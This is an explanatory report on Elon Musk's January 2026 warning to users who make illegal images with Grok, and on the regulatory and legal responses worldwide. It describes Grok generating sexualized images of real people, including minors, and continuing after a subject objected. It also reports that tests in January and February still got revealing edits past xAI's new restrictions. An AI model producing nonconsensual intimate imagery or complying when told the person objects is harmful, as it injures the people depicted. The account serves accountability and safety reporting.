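# Elon Musk's January 2026 Post on Consequences for Illegal Grok-Generated Content

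## The post of 3 January 2026 and what prompted it

On 3 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that people who make illegal material with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." Grok is an AI chatbot and image generator available on X and through its own website and app. It was developed by another Musk company, xAI, which later became SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). In the days before the post, X users had been asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children, and Grok had been posting the results publicly.

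Musk was replying to the X user DogeDesigner, who had written that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen for writing something bad. PTI's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will* (2026), an Indian news-agency report of 4 January, quotes the post: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." DogeDesigner added that Grok's output depends a lot on what the user puts in. Musk accepted that view in his reply and threatened consequences for users who made illegal content with Grok.

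Sources disagree on the date of Musk's post. PTI put it on Saturday 3 January, a day after India's IT ministry ordered X to remove obscene material made with Grok. BestMediaInfo reproduced DogeDesigner's post with the same date, and *Live Coverage*, Futurism's running timeline (Dupré, 2026), also gives the 3rd. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026), a CNN story about a suit xAI filed in July, dates the post quoted in the suit to 6 January. That post can't be the original, because PTI had printed the words two days earlier, but it may be a repeat. Musk did return to the warning at some point, adding "We're not kidding", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images*, though it is unclear whether xAI's lawyers were quoting that later post.

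### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

xAI released Grok in November 2023. The company boasted that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems turned down, as Newcombe recalled in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. On X the chatbot has its own account, @Grok. A user could reply to another person's photograph, tag the account and type a request, and @Grok would post an edited copy in the same thread, where the person in the picture and everyone else could see it. Nudification is the name for using AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed, or nearly so. It is one source of nonconsensual intimate imagery: nude or sexual images of a real person, authentic or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without that person's consent.

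The first reported cases date from May 2025. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed users asking Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs. Maiberg (2025) broke the story for 404 Media in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*. Grok rejected requests for full nudity but returned images of the women in lingerie or bikinis, Newcombe wrote, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya. When Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, challenged the chatbot about it, the generated reply, which was not a company statement, included an admission of "a gap in our safeguards" and a promise to review policy. X had not responded to 404 Media by the time the story ran.

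xAI went on to launch Grok Imagine, a generator of pictures and videos with a "spicy mode" for adult content, which Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, took as the start of the trouble. Child-safety and civil-society groups saw it coming. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Reuters, for *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), that they had warned in August 2025 that xAI's image generation was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized."

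Around Christmas X added an "Edit image" button, first in its app and then on the web, and Musk promoted it. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) explained that any user could edit any picture on X without asking or notifying the person who had posted it, and PiunikaWeb (2025) found no way to opt out. X's terms of service, quoted in Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), give the company a licence to modify whatever users post and to pass that licence on to others. That licence does not amount to consent from the person pictured. Erika Hilton, a Brazilian lawmaker who reported Grok and X to prosecutors, argued that nobody gives up the right to their own image by accepting a network's terms of use.

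Dupré dates the take-off of the undressing trend to 28–31 December. On the 31st, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the explosion of interest to that post. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. The timing suggests that Musk's post contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because the trend was already under way and the edit button was only about a week old.

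Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself with her cat just before midnight that evening. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would not comply. Nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X, and Reuters reported that when she protested, copycats asked for more explicit ones.

### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure what was happening, and they did not all measure the same thing.

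*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the French nonprofit AI Forensics, used a Google vision model to describe about 20,000 images that @Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. About 53% showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults in most countries, and it covers young people in any clothing, as AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) made clear. Bouchaud reviewed those roughly 400 images by hand and found 30 that showed young or very young women and girls in minimal attire. That is a small share of the sample, but Grok was by then producing hundreds of thousands of images.

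Reuters examined a much smaller sample but looked at requests as well as results. In ten minutes around midday US Eastern time on 2 January, its reporters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. This total, a little over a quarter of the attempts, is best read as a minimum because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

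Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed @Grok's output over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted 6,700 images an hour that she identified as sexually suggestive or nudifying, a figure many later accounts repeated. The next five websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Oh's count covers a single day in the middle of the surge, so extrapolating it to a month would be misleading.

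The totals in the millions are extrapolations. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to identify women and sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. From this they estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 in a case the court dismissed, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprinted the center's table. The sample held 12,995 sexualized images, which the center scaled up to 3,002,712, and 101 sexualized images of likely children, which it scaled up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives the estimate for children a range of about 19,000 to 28,000,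 and the AI tool that sorted the images may also have made mistakes. The 101 images in the sample are actual pictures, and 29 of them were still public on X on 15 January, Holyrood reported.

The center also counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear as sexualized, and the researchers did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. The three million may therefore include images of people who never existed and images that users made by editing their own pictures.

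Musk's post threatened only people who made *illegal* content, and not every sexualized image is illegal. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal nearly everywhere, and in many countries the term includes AI-generated images. DiResta and Szóka (2026) explained in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* that in the United States the First Amendment protects images of wholly invented children unless they are obscene, but several appeals courts have denied that protection to images made by altering pictures of real children. Even so, they thought bikini edits of a 14-year-old actress probably did not meet the legal definition of CSAM. For images of adults, much depends on consent, which no classifier can determine from a picture. Nobody has established how many of the three million images were illegal, or in which countries.

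### What Musk and X promised

The day before the warning, Musk posted laugh-cry emojis in response to bikini edits of famous people, including himself. Reuters reported that he replied with another when a user compared their feed to a bar packed with bikini-clad women. xAI answered press inquiries with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies".

In his post of 3 January, Musk did not say who would impose the consequences, as Dupré noted. X's official Safety account then said that X would act itself and involve the authorities where needed. *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that X removes illegal content, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), permanently suspends accounts and works with governments and police "as necessary". In the United States, companies usually report suspected CSAM to the National Center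 for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (Roboin, 2026) records that the Safety account also repeated Musk's sentence with a small addition, so that the warning applied to anyone "using or prompting" Grok. The addition covers a person who types a request under someone else's photograph but uploads nothing, because @Grok posts the result. New terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January, likewise made users responsible for the AI content they created.

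The pledge consisted of removal, permanent suspension and referral to the police. It included no change to Grok, and Chan reported that users could still get it to put women in transparent bikinis on 6 January. Neither Musk nor X accepted any duty to prevent the images.

Musk's promise was also narrower than the companies' existing rules. DiResta and Szóka pointed out that X already banned unwanted sexual objectification of a person, whether or not it was legal, and KEYT reported that xAI's acceptable use policy barred some sexual depictions of real people. Those rules could cover a degrading but lawful Grok edit of a woman's picture, which Musk's promise did not, but reporting such an edit did not always help. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported two such edits of her and received no response. When she reported another post by one of the users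 responsible, X replied that it had found no violation.

On 14 January Musk went further and said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, Reuters reported. He wrote that Grok makes images only when a user asks and will refuse anything illegal. He blamed exceptions on "adversarial hacking" and said the company fixed such bugs at once. The first claim is literally consistent with most of the evidence above, because the pictures of children that Bouchaud found by hand mostly showed bikinis or transparent clothes, but few critics were asking only about nudity. Bouchaud had also documented Grok complying when a user asked for an explicitly sexual scene with a teenager who had posted a picture of herself, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that Grok refuses illegal requests. Later that day X announced that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing,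 five days after it had limited the account's image tools to paying users.

### Is Grok like a pen?

DogeDesigner and Musk were right that users are to blame for the illegal images they request. Grok produced nothing until somebody typed a request, and that person chose both the victim and the alteration. People commit many crimes with lawful tools, and the seller of the tool is not usually held responsible. Critics mostly accept that users are to blame, but they dispute that this clears the company. Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, for example, said that X should have banned users who asked for illegal content, but she also called the episode "entirely predictable and avoidable".

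The comparison with a pen fails first because a pen can't refuse to write, while Musk's own defence on 14 January was that Grok refuses illegal requests. If so, somebody at xAI decides what it refuses. When Bloomberg tested ChatGPT, it would not put real people in sexualized clothing, and Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that users of other mainstream models had to be "pretty creative, pretty devious" to get risky content.

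*Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) lists the points at which a company makes this choice. The company selects the training data and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Grok's system prompt included a line telling it not to assume that certain youthful words meant a subject was underage. The company can also rewrite a user's request before the model acts on it and screen the finished picture. Grok was already marking some images as not safe for work and posting them behind a click-through warning. Salvaggio argued that xAI could have used the same detector to stop those images from appearing at all. Even without any legal theory, it seems that xAI could detect at least some of these pictures and chose to label them instead of blocking them.

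On X, the company's own account also published the images in public replies, whereas someone who makes an abusive picture with a pen or Photoshop still has to publish it themselves. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that she had replied to Grok that she did not consent. Grok acknowledged this, she said, "and then it continued producing the images, and they only got more explicit." One of the altered photographs showed her at 14, according to VnExpress' *Ashley St. Clair considers legal action*. She soon sued, arguing in her filing that xAI was "directly liable" for what its chatbot made, People Daily's *Elon Musk's baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok* reported.

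The last difference, over who makes the image, has the greatest legal consequences. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from most civil liability for content that other people provide. Musk's sentence fits that scheme, because if prompting Grok is the same as uploading a file, the user provides the image and X only hosts it. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, rejected the premise, telling Bloomberg that Grok is "actually generating and creating the image." James Rubinowitz, a New York attorney, and Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, made much the same argument in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, was more cautious and told Nolan that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's output is a third party's speech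 or the platform's own.

As Lawfare noted, the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material as a content provider. Under that wording, both the user who requested an image and the company whose model generated it could be held responsible.

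## Letters from Congress and action by governments and regulators

Musk's post threatened users, but most of the public authorities that responded asked what X and xAI had done to prevent the images. In some countries, they also threatened the company with penalties.

### India's order and the blocks in Southeast Asia

India's IT ministry acted first. On 2 January, the day before Musk's post, it told X to remove obscene material made with Grok and to report within 72 hours on what it had done. The ministry warned that X could lose its protection from liability for users' posts if it did not comply. Indian law gives platforms this protection, which is much like Section 230, only if they exercise due diligence. Without that protection, Indian courts could hold X responsible for images that Musk wanted to blame on users.

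X's first answer did not satisfy the ministry. By 11 January, Indian officials had told reporters that X had admitted its mistake, promised to follow Indian law, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. If those figures are right, some users faced consequences, but only after the Indian government threatened X.

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI. It complained that the companies' replies relied mainly on user reports of bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design. The Philippines blocked the chatbot on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

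None of the blocks lasted long. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, when X said it had added safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X wrote to the government describing its precautions. All three governments got promises about the product, which Musk's post had not offered. It is unclear how much the blocks contributed to X's changes, because X had announced its main restriction on edits of real people on 14 January, before the Philippines acted.

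Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and asked for improvements. Japan's AI law carries no penalties, and X had not replied a week later.

### Letters from members of Congress

Three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google on 9 January. The senators asked the companies to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk had dealt with the images, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office. Both stores have rules against disturbing and offensive content, which the senators took to include nonconsensual sexual images. They added that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps that let users lawfully report immigration raids when the Department of Homeland Security objected. They argued that inaction over Grok would undermine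 the companies' claim, made in court and in public, that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

An app store can remove an app without proving that anyone broke the law, so the senators did not need to establish who had made the images. Both apps were still available on 15 January, when a coalition of campaign groups repeated the demand.

Representatives Madeleine Dean and María Elvira Salazar and Senator Amy Klobuchar instead asked the Justice Department to investigate that month. All three had helped write the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent. *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation* (2026), from Dean's office, quotes their view that the Grok images "may violate" the law. The letter was unusual because Salazar is a Republican.

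On 15 January eight Democratic senators led by Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to X, Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Snap and Reddit. The letter, which Blunt Rochester's office published in full in *Senator Blunt Rochester Leads Colleagues in Letter to Tech Companies* (2026), made nine requests, with answers due on 29 January. The senators asked whether each company's definition of nonconsensual intimate imagery covered pictures that are sexual but not nude, many of which Musk's promise did not cover. They also asked how the companies blocked edits that produce such images, kept accounts from profiting from them and notified victims. Only one request concerned removing offending users. The senators told the companies to preserve internal messages, risk assessments and policy drafts, which could matter in later litigation.

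A day later Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and 11 colleagues wrote to Musk. By then X had limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and the members said Musk had "monetized this feature" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images*, 2026). Lofgren told the news site NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the committee to sign and that none had. She asked whether Republicans now thought criticizing Musk was "tantamount to criticizing the President himself".

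That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit everything Republicans did. Salazar signed the letter to the Justice Department, no Republican senator blocked a bill on sexual deepfakes that month, and a Republican committee chairman later questioned xAI about its reports of child abuse. Republicans seem to have been more willing to act against the abuse in general than to join Democrats in publicly rebuking Musk.

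The Pentagon announced in January that it would adopt Grok. In February Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether X or anyone else would have access to the department's prompts and logs, and how the department would handle SpaceX's purchase of xAI (Senator Ossoff's office, *Grok letter to DoD Hegseth*, 2026).

On 19 February, Frank Pallone, Jan Schakowsky and Yvette Clarke, the senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and two of its subcommittees, asked Musk when he had learned that users could get non-consensual sexualized images from Grok, and which safeguards existed when X introduced the "Edit image" button. They also asked how many images the tool had produced and how many X had removed. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Investigate Elon Musk’s Grok for Spreading Rampant Non-Consensual, Sexualized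 Content* (2026) gives 5 March as the deadline for answers. The three argued that the abuse was "clearly foreseeable" because consumer groups had asked for federal investigations of Grok Imagine in August 2025, and Musk had released the editing tool anyway.

Ossoff wrote directly to Musk on 1 April, urging him to take proactive steps against the misuse of Grok and to stop helping other companies' nudification apps reach users through X (Ossoff, 2026, *Letter to X re Nudify Apps*). He combined two separate estimates of the scale of the abuse and dated them to December, although both covered periods that fell mostly in January.

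Musk and his companies do not appear to have published answers to any of these letters. The Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could not compel a response.

### Grassley's questions about reports to NCMEC

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, did get an answer to his inquiry, which covered eight companies and was not prompted by the undressing trend. The inquiry bears directly on Musk's promise because X had promised to work with the police, and for CSAM that depends on whether companies' reports to NCMEC allow officers to find the people involved.

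In 2025, xAI sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) more than 135,000 reports, but over 90% were at first of no use to investigators because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC staff met xAI at its headquarters and then had to take the matter to X Corp., the company that runs X. After X Corp. stepped in, xAI resent all the past reports with fuller information, including locations.

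Grassley (2026) wrote to Musk on 8 April, asking for records of NCMEC's feedback and an account of the steps xAI had taken since. Wifredo Fernández, a government-affairs executive at xAI, replied on the day of the deadline. Fernández (2026) dated NCMEC's complaint to late 2025 and wrote that xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January. He added that every report sent in 2026 included IP addresses, as well as names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI had them.

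xAI was therefore still fixing the reports that would have let the police act on Musk's warning when he posted it. Fernández also wrote that the company had sent more than 127,000 reports in less than four months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

NCMEC told Grassley in August that xAI's reports had improved and now included the text of image requests where relevant. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the resubmitted reports among the results of Grassley's oversight. xAI says it finished them three months before Grassley opened the inquiry, so he probably deserves credit only for some of the later improvements.

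### The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers AI-made fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. "Intimate" means showing nudity or sexual conduct, so most bikini edits probably fall outside the law.

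It is an offence to publish an image or threaten to publish it, but not merely to make one. This is hard to apply to X, where @Grok posted the images that users requested. A prosecutor would have to show either that the user published an image by requesting it or that the company knowingly published it.

Since May 2026 the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply. This duty begins only after a victim has found and reported an image, and it does not require a company to stop its AI from making one.

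On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed a second measure, the DEFIANCE Act, which Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) describes as a response to the uproar over X. It would let people depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes sue in federal court. According to Semblen's guide to the bill, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), they could sue anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, held it intending to share it, or requested and received it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and victims would have ten years to sue.

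This bill comes closest to Musk's view of all the measures discussed in Washington. The phrase "requested and received" describes a person who prompts Grok. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* (2026) pointed out that the bill would not make platforms liable for deepfakes that others share on them. A company whose model generated the picture might still count as having made it, but the victim would then have to prove that the company knew of the lack of consent or recklessly ignored it.

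The House has not voted on the bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead sponsor there, blamed politics in July, saying the bill was stuck because her name was on it (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote (CBS News, 2026, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the Senate will have to start again.

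### State attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, its criminal law on child abuse images and its ban on unfair business practices. The demand applies whether xAI or the user is considered the creator of a Grok image, because xAI may be helping to create illegal material even if the user is the creator.

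Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. On 17 February he said in an interview that the investigation was continuing and that his office was building a program to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

On 23 January, a bipartisan group of 35 other attorneys general, including those of Kansas, Kentucky, Wyoming, New York and Washington, wrote to xAI. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) lists their four demands: that xAI explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove existing ones, act against the users who had made them, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Musk had promised only to remove illegal content and act against the users who made it.

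The attorneys general accepted that "bad actors" among users shared the blame and that other AI tools had similar problems. They singled out xAI because they believed it had designed the behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", as the law firm Kelley Drye recounts in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also acknowledged that xAI's recent restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of images. By November, two Democratic attorneys general had sued several of Musk's companies, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

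### Britain's investigation and the charge of censorship

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once they know of it. Intimate image abuse and CSAM are priority offences under the act. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continued non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court to have X blocked in the UK.

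The possibility that Britain would block X started a transatlantic dispute. On 9 January Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images unlawful and said he had asked for "all options to be on the table". Musk replied that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, threatened Britain with sanctions if it banned X.

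The objection has some force against a block, which would cut millions of people off from lawful speech because of one feature's output. Ofcom itself said that blocking would be a significant intervention and was unlikely to be routine because of its effect on freedom of expression. The objection is much weaker against the investigation, which concerns whether X took reasonable steps against images that were already illegal to share.

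The law also had a gap. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that the act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. An image that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, generally falls outside the act unless it is pornographic, in which case the main requirement is an age check. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where @Grok posted its pictures publicly, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

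From 6 February it was an offence in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. The law thus held users responsible for asking Grok for such images, much as Musk had said X would, while Ofcom continued to examine the company.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal content, without making any finding on them. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok, and X had fixed it. The investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision.

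### The European Commission, privacy regulators and French prosecutors

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create, and to do so before launching a feature that could add to those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. The Commission could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it had not reached a decision by early December 2026. In December 2025 it had fined X €120 million under the same law over matters unrelated to Grok, and senior American officials had condemned that fine as an attack on US companies and free speech.

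On 3 February the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating whether X and xAI used people's personal data, including photographs, lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. The investigation covers Grok's development as well as its use, so it can include xAI, which Ofcom's could not. Later that month Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a similar inquiry, which also covers whether X assessed the privacy risks beforehand. Either authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and neither appears to have announced a decision.

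On 11 June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner announced that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law, a finding against the company itself. He cannot impose fines under that law. In the spring, a Canadian parliamentary committee had amended a criminal-law bill on sexual deepfakes to cover "nearly nude" images, which would include many of the bikini edits that the US Take It Down Act does not seem to cover.

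Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images under way by 3 March, about half of them involving CSAM. French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January, calling it "manifestly illegal". The Paris prosecutor's office added sexual deepfakes to an existing criminal inquiry into X. That inquiry began with allegations about X's algorithms and data extraction, and it also covers Holocaust denial. Under French law, publishing a sexual deepfake without consent can bring two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

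French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Musk called the search a political attack. Prosecutors summoned him and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April, but Musk did not attend. The prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

After the Grok affair, EU lawmakers also amended the AI Act to ban nudification systems and systems that generate CSAM. The ban was part of a wider package of amendments that took effect in July, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Fines for prohibited practices are the highest under the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

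The ban applies most clearly to apps whose purpose is undressing people in pictures. Grok has many other uses, and how the ban applies to it may depend on how well its safeguards work. The AI Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban applies to the company that supplies the system. Someone who privately asks a chatbot for such a picture would still be subject to national criminal law.

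## What X and xAI changed in Grok and its rules

X's first response included no fix for Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out, and the companies did not begin changing the product until six days after Musk's post. Some of the changes were safeguards, which stop the software from making an image no matter who asks for it. Others were rules against certain requests, which were all that Musk's promise to punish users required. The company can enforce such rules only after it notices that someone has broken them.

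### The restrictions of January and March

On 9 January, X stopped the @Grok account from making images for users who did not pay. Free users who asked for one got a link to subscribe instead. Futurism (2026) noted that the limit did not change what Grok would produce for subscribers. The limit also did not cover X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app, which stayed free. The website and app were the more serious omission, because Wired had reported that people were making far more graphic material there than on X, and when AI Forensics examined 800 recovered pieces of content, almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual acts.

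Critics accused X of charging for abuse. Payment details make subscribers easier to identify, which would help X find and punish offenders if it meant to. But they don't prevent Grok from generating any picture a subscriber asks for.

X announced its main safeguard on 14 January, saying it had taken "technological measures" to stop the @Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block applied to all X users, including paying ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

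X announced a weaker restriction the same day. It blocked altered photographs of this kind worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of real people in revealing clothing only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI was to apply the same geoblocking (switching a feature off only in certain countries) in the Grok app.

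Geoblocking, like Musk's post, covers only illegal content. Musk also wrote in January that Grok's operating principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state." On this view, xAI needs no standard beyond the law, and Grok may make any image that legislators have not banned, even if the person pictured objects. Many bikini edits of adults are probably lawful in the United States, so the geoblock need not apply to them there. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement.

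X had just adopted a worldwide ban for the @Grok account, including in places where the edits were lawful, so it was evidently able to set its own standard when it wanted to. The geoblock instead followed local law, which has some merit because applying the strictest country's rules everywhere would let one government decide what people in all other countries could make. But X did not say which countries the geoblock covered, which made the restriction hard for outsiders to check.

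By 19 March xAI had reportedly closed Grok Imagine to free users of the website and app, who had kept access after the January paywall. Both restrictions limited who could use the tool without changing what it would generate.

X later added a setting to its iPhone app that lets people "block modifications by Grok" when they upload a picture. The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January had asked for such an option. The Verge tested the setting and found that it only stopped other users from tagging @Grok under the picture with editing instructions. Grok could still edit the picture in other ways. The setting also leaves the choice to the uploader, who may not be the person in the picture. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, had told PBS in January that people without an account on X or Grok were also at risk, because others could post pictures of them or their children.

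| Date (2026) | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits @Grok's image replies to paying subscribers | Anyone could use the "Edit image" button and Grok's website and app |
| 14 January | X blocks @Grok worldwide from editing real people into revealing clothing | The Grok app, and a Grok tool for verified X users, still made such edits on 26 January |
| 14 January | X and xAI announce geoblocking of images of real people in revealing clothing | Users could make them wherever they were legal |
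| By 19 March | xAI reportedly limits Grok Imagine on the website and app to subscribers | Subscribers kept access |
| After January | X lets uploaders block edits by @Grok | Grok could still edit the picture by other routes |

### What testers found

Journalists began testing the main block within hours. Peters reported in The Verge's *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that the Grok app was still making revealing edits of real people for a free account on the evening of 14 January. A later Verge test found that Grok would still undress men for free in the app, on the website and on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

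On 26 January CBS News asked Grok to put one of the network's reporters, who had agreed to the test, into a transparent bikini. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that Grok complied in the free app and in the tool that X offers to verified users, on a device in Britain and over connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. The test used a handful of prompts about one person, so it shows that the edits were still possible but not how often Grok would make them. X could also reply that it had promised to restrict only the @Grok account, which posts in public, though most readers of the announcement probably missed that limit.

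In its accompanying text, Grok wrote that it did not know who was in the photograph and was treating the request as "fictional/fun image editing". A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence of how it works, but this one matches what Grok did, which was to make the edit without any sign that the person had consented.

Reuters ran a much larger trial and published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented a story for each request, usually that the picture showed a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

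The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the pictures would be used to degrade that person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child, and later that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying, but Grok kept making them.

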